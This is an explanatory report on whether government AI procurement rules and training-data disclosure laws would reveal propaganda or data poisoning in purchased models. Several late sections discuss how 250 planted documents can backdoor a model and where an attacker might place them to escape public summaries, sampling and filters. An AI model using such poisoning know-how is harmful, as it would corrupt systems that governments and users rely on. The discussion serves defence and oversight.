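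Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procedures, and the Department of Energy (2026) passed the requirements on to its contracting staff in May. Agencies need only add the terms to existing contracts where practicable, before extending them at the latest. They don't have to apply the memo to models they obtain under a free open-source licence, though OMB tells them to check such models before use. The memo lapses in December 2027 unless OMB renews it. Hickok (2026) criticises it in Lawfare for letting sellers evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

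### Prompts and filters are not training data

An agency that wants more than the minimum can ask for what OMB calls enhanced transparency. Most of the items this covers concern what the developer deliberately did to the model. They include system prompts (standing instructions the model receives before the user's question), the types of answer that filters block, the results of bias tests, and any changes the seller made to satisfy a foreign regulator. Sellers that didn't develop the model may have to disclose the controls they added. Agencies can also ask about any training outside the United States and the country where it took place.

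The closest it comes to covering training data is a request for "actions undertaken that would impact the factuality and grounding" of answers. A developer could respond by describing its filters against propaganda, or just as well by saying that it tuned the model to cite its sources.

The assistant in the Chinese ship case could have had a system prompt instructing it to prefer American official sources, and a filter that blocked some answers about nuclear components. Disclosing both would help the analyst understand why the assistant had discounted a foreign harbour log or refused a question, but she still would not know whether the model had learned about Chinese shipping from a propaganda network.

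| What the buyer wants to know | Would prompts and filters show it? | Would training data show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the seller told the model to favour a viewpoint | Yes, if the instruction is in the prompt | Only if the slant came from tuning examples |
| Why the model refuses a subject | Often | Sometimes, from the tuning examples |
| Whether the model learned from a hostile state's pages | No | Yes, if the record is detailed enough |
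| Whether its knowledge of one country is older than the rest | No | Yes, if the record gives dates by language |
| Whether an outsider planted a backdoor | No | Only if someone recognises the planted documents |

OMB's emphasis suits the executive order, which forbids slant that a developer adds intentionally. It is also practical, because an official can read a system prompt in an hour but nobody could read all of a model's training text. But someone outside the company can plant text in the training data, so a developer could follow the neutrality principle perfectly and still sell a poisoned model.

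### The Pentagon's templates

On 20 October 2026 John Tenaglia, who heads the Pentagon's contracting policy office, sent templates for putting OMB's principles into contracts to recipients including the armed services and US Special Operations Command. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes three attachments: a memorandum in which the office that needs the system selects the transparency requirements, wording that tells bidders which documents to submit, and terms for the contract itself.

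Officials may ask about model training, evaluations and filters, depending on the use and risk, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*. A contractor has 15 business days to respond to a written notice about an answer that seems to violate the unbiased AI principles. That is fast enough to address a pattern of slanted answers, but too slow to help a commander who already has aircraft in the air.

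Components may adapt the templates, so one office might demand an account of the training data and another might accept a model card. *DOD's New AI Procurement Guidance Could Stifle Competition* (Lyskawa, 2026) reports a concern that officials could apply the guidance's broad wording unevenly and deter smaller contractors.

The Pentagon's other contract plans make it more important for the government to know what data a model was trained on. Inside Government Contracts' *Pentagon Releases Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) notes that the department intends to require sellers to permit "any lawful use" of their systems. A legal commentary, *Governance as a “Blocker”*, argues that such language moves responsibility for managing risk from the seller to the government. A buyer that takes on the risk of using a model for targeting or intelligence has more reason to know what shaped the model's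 answers.

### The General Services Administration's clause

A separate clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs shared purchasing contracts for federal agencies, took effect on 19 October 2026. It mainly protects the data an agency puts into a model and gets out of it. According to the law firm Wiley's alert, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, contractors must report a material violation within 72 hours and show that they checked their subcontractors, partly through signed attestations.

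The clause defines a "Fully Open Model" as one whose code, weights, and training, validation and testing datasets are all public. An "Open-Weight Model" publishes its weights but not its training code and data, so someone can download it and still not know what it learned from. However, the clause uses the fully open category to exempt contractors from having to pass its terms on origin, ownership and foreign control down to subcontractors.

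Passing duties down the supply chain is difficult because an agency rarely buys from the developer. One company may train the model, another host it and a third build it into the product. OMB accepts that information gets scarcer the further the seller is from the developer. Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) notes that the contractor remains responsible even when it doesn't control the model, and may depend on the developer to learn of system changes, security incidents and modifications for foreign governments. PSC (2026), a trade association of government contractors, said that an earlier draft's requirements to pass duties down were unworkable for developers of open-weight models. These developers may have put their models online for free and have no contract with anyone in the chain.

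### Public summaries in Europe and California

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, including open-source models, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. The European Commission's template, issued in July 2025, covers public datasets, licensed data, scraped websites, user data and synthetic data (text that other models generated). For scraped data, a developer must list the top 10% of web domains, ranked by how much content it took from each. Small and medium-sized companies must list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

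The duty to publish a summary of training data began in August 2025 for new models. Developers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply, so a government using a model from 2024 may find no summary. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand fuller technical documentation, including the origin of the data and how the developer filtered it, but must keep this documentation confidential.

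California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers to post a "high-level summary" of the datasets behind any generative AI system they offer to Californians. The law lists 12 topics, including the datasets' sources or owners, the rough number of data points, when the developer collected the data, whether the datasets contain copyrighted or personal material, and whether the developer cleaned them. A developer can describe its sources without naming any websites. The law sets no penalty of its own, so enforcement depends on California's general consumer and competition law.

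Public buyers in Europe can also use the European Commission's voluntary model contract clauses for AI, which were updated in March 2025. The version for high-risk systems follows the AI Act's rules on data governance, which cover how a supplier collected its training data and where the data came from. A buyer who uses the clauses can enforce these points against the supplier without waiting for a regulator.

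### What covers an assistant on a secret network

Under American law, most systems that are used for intelligence, military command or weapons, or that are protected as classified, count as "national security systems", but those used for routine office work such as payroll do not. Both White House memos exclude national security systems, so they don't cover an assistant that reads intercepts, but they do cover a similar one that answers staff questions about pensions.

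| Rule | Disclosure about training data | Consequence for the seller | National security |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-25-22 | Documentation encouraged | Whatever the contract provides | Exempts intelligence agencies and national security systems |
| M-26-04 | Cards to the agency; more on request | Loss of the contract if it refuses to correct a violation | Exempts national security systems, but encourages agencies to apply it |
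| Pentagon templates | Whatever the purchasing office selects | 15 business days to answer a notice; possible breach of a material term | Unclear from public accounts |
| EU AI Act | Public summary, with the largest scraped domains | Fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes |
| AB 2013 | Public high-level summary | No specific penalty | Exempts systems built for these purposes and available only to a federal body |

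The Vanguard USA notes that reporting on the Pentagon's templates does not make clear how they treat national security systems. That treatment will determine whether the templates cover the tools that matter most for intelligence.

The European and Californian exemptions matter less than they seem to, because many government models are copies of commercial ones. The EU's exemption covers AI systems, while the duty to publish a summary of training data falls on the model's developer. If a company sells a model to the European public and also installs it on a ministry's secret network, it still has to publish the summary, which the ministry can read. The summary won't cover any extra training the company did for the ministry alone.

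For exempt systems, OMB refers American agencies to other, softer policies, such as the Pentagon's responsible-AI strategy. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) covers a Government Accountability Office review of ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Officials on four of the ten said their project's requirements did not align with the department's responsible-AI principles. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said the principles come from a memo, not a binding department instruction.

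Congress has put a firmer duty on the Pentagon. Section 1513 of the defence act for fiscal 2026 requires it to develop a risk-based security framework for the AI it buys, and lists data poisoning among the risks. But sellers will owe nothing specific under the section until the Pentagon writes the requirements and they appear in sellers' contracts.

The Department of Homeland Security's updated directive on using and buying AI lets its chief AI officer waive any requirement, according to FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*.

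### Banning the supplier

Governments sometimes exclude a company entirely, so they do not need to examine its data. Section 805 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2024 bars the Department of Defense from signing, renewing or extending a contract with a Chinese military company. Companies contest such measures. The Chinese technology group Alibaba sued the department, which cited a court order in that suit when it revised the relevant purchasing rules in July (Department of Defense, 2026).

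A ban can keep out a developer that might slant its model for a hostile state, but it doesn't address what an accepted developer's model learned from the web. An early draft of GSA's clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), defined "American AI Systems" as those developed and produced in the United States. A model that a Californian company trained on a web archive full of Pravda pages would qualify. GSA later narrowed the restrictions on foreign technology after industry criticism, according to Legal 500's *GSA Finalizes New AI Contract Clause* (2026).

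Governments can also exclude a company for reasons unrelated to its data. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in 2026, and the company has asked the full federal appeals court in Washington to rehear its challenge. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* traces the government's break with the company to a dispute over whether the Pentagon could use Anthropic's model for "all lawful purposes". Analysts should therefore not infer that a company on an exclusion list trained its model on worse sources, or that a company off the list has clean data.

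### How much developers disclose in practice

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers out of 100 on what they publish about their models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in the December 2025 edition. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

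The Index counts only public information, so a government may learn more in private negotiations. The 2025 edition came out before the EU could fine anyone, and some developers may have published more since. A low score shows that a buyer who relies on public documents will often learn little, not that the data is bad. The Pentagon has reportedly made a deal for xAI's chatbot Grok.

### Would a summary reveal 250 planted pages?

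In the October 2025 study, 250 documents produced a backdoor. An attacker could put that many on a small website. Suppose a developer scrapes one million sites and, following the EU template, lists the 100,000 largest by volume, and that a site needs about 200 ordinary pages to make the list.

| Where the attacker puts the 250 pages | What the public summary shows |
|---|---|
| One small site | The site's name, among 100,000 others |
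| Ten sites with 25 pages each | Nothing |
| Comments and posts on a large, respected forum | The forum's name, as expected |

The summary does not alert the buyer even when it lists the site, because the name alone gives no reason for suspicion. A small company that lists only its 1,000 largest domains would probably leave the site out.

The list is more useful against large-scale propaganda. A service could compare it with a register of known propaganda sites, and if the developer had scraped many Pravda domains, the service would have a reason to test the model on Pravda's claims. This comparison would still miss copies on other sites, where most of the Chinese state text described earlier turned up.

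A buyer can learn from a public summary which languages, periods and large publishers shaped a model. This helps the buyer spot slant and outdated knowledge, but not data poisoning, for which an attacker needs only a few hundred pages.

### Bills of materials and signed statements

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components in a program, and the SPDX and CycloneDX formats can also describe models and datasets. Since September 2026, Pentagon teams that write software with AI help have had to keep a record of the models, versions and "significant datasets" they used. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* quotes the rule as calling this record "analogous to the SBOM". The rule covers the building and testing of software, not the training of chatbots that the department buys.

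A bill of materials for a purchased model would list each training dataset with its version and hash. Its main use would be to identify affected models after a dataset is found to be compromised. If researchers discover that someone tampered with the March edition of a public dataset, a service with six assistants could find out within minutes which of them were trained on it. Without such records, it would have to ask six sellers and wait. But if the tampered pages came in through the developer's own web crawl, the entry would be something like "web crawl, 2025", and the service could not tell from it whether the model was affected.

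A signed statement adds legal risk for the seller. The seller could state that it removed all pages from a given list of domains, or sign a list of its training files' hashes on the day training began. In a later investigation, the hashes would show whether the files the seller hands over are the ones it listed. They wouldn't prove that it trained the model on those files and no others. A seller that doesn't know about planted pages in its data can also honestly sign that it knows of none.

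### Inspection under secrecy and independent audit

A government could send cleared inspectors to examine the data on the developer's premises, but reading samples would accomplish little. If 250 of 260 million training documents were planted, an inspector reading one document a minute would need about 17,000 hours, on average, to reach the first planted one.

| Documents read at random | Working time for one person | Chance of reading at least one planted document |
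|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 4 weeks | 1% |
| 100,000 | About 11 months | 9% |
| 1,000,000 | About 9 years | 62% |

An inspector might read a planted document without recognising it. Searching the data for a suspected trigger, as anyone can with an open dataset, works better than reading it. An intelligence service would not want the company to see its search terms, so it would need its own copy of the data or a machine at the company's site that company staff can't monitor.

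An independent auditor could test the developer's filter instead of its data by adding harmless marked documents to the pipeline before filtering and counting how many get through. If the filter caught 940 of 1,000, about 15 of an attacker's 250 pages would get through at the same rate, far below the 100 that were too few to plant a backdoor in the 2025 study. If the attacker planted 10,000 pages, about 600 would get through. The test would give a buyer a measured catch rate, while a model card only describes the filter, but the rate would be too optimistic if real attackers disguise their pages better than the auditor does.

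Auditing the filter also fits the pace of purchasing better. The Pentagon wants new models in use within 30 days of their public release and treats this as a primary criterion for future purchases, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). One inspector could spend those 30 days reading the 10,000 documents in the table's top row, for a 1% chance. An auditor who had already tested the developer's pipeline would only have to check what had changed since.

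The government needs staff to read what sellers disclose. The Pentagon's responsible-AI division is short of staff, and KJZZ reports that the accountability office thinks the division is unlikely to fill its vacancies. Disclosures that nobody reads protect the seller more than the buyer, because the seller can later show that it told the government.

### The developers' objections

Developers say the choice and filtering of training data are trade secrets. xAI made this argument when it sued California over AB 2013 in December 2025. The argument has some force, because competitors can use similar computers and published methods, so data selection may be what makes one model better than another. OMB partly accepts it, and advises agencies not to demand sensitive technical data such as model weights. GSA's June draft also included trade-secret protections, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA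 Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*. But secrecy is a stronger reason not to publish the information than to keep it from government inspectors, since defence contractors already show the government designs that they keep from rivals.

Copyright is probably the more pressing worry. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a suit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries, and a detailed list of sources would help other rights holders decide whom to sue. Secret inspection reduces this risk, but a court might still order the government to hand over its notes. The government needs to know only whether hostile text got into the data, so its inspection could ignore whether the developer paid for the rest. Authors would object that the state was helping a supplier conceal unlawful copying, and a government that buys the model has its own interest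 in not finding out about it.

Developers can also argue that disclosure would help attackers. A list of scraped sites, like a published allowlist, shows an adversary where to plant text. Text planted after training can't affect that model, but developers return to the same sites for the next one. Disclosure helps attackers little with obvious targets such as Wikipedia and Common Crawl, which developers are known to use. It helps them more with an obscure technical forum that one company relies on for a rare language. The EU's template handles this fairly well because it names the largest sites and leaves out most small ones. But leaving out small sites also hides an attacker's small site from the buyer, so a public list can't both protect small sites and expose an attacker's. A confidential list, searchable by a few cleared officials, could do both.
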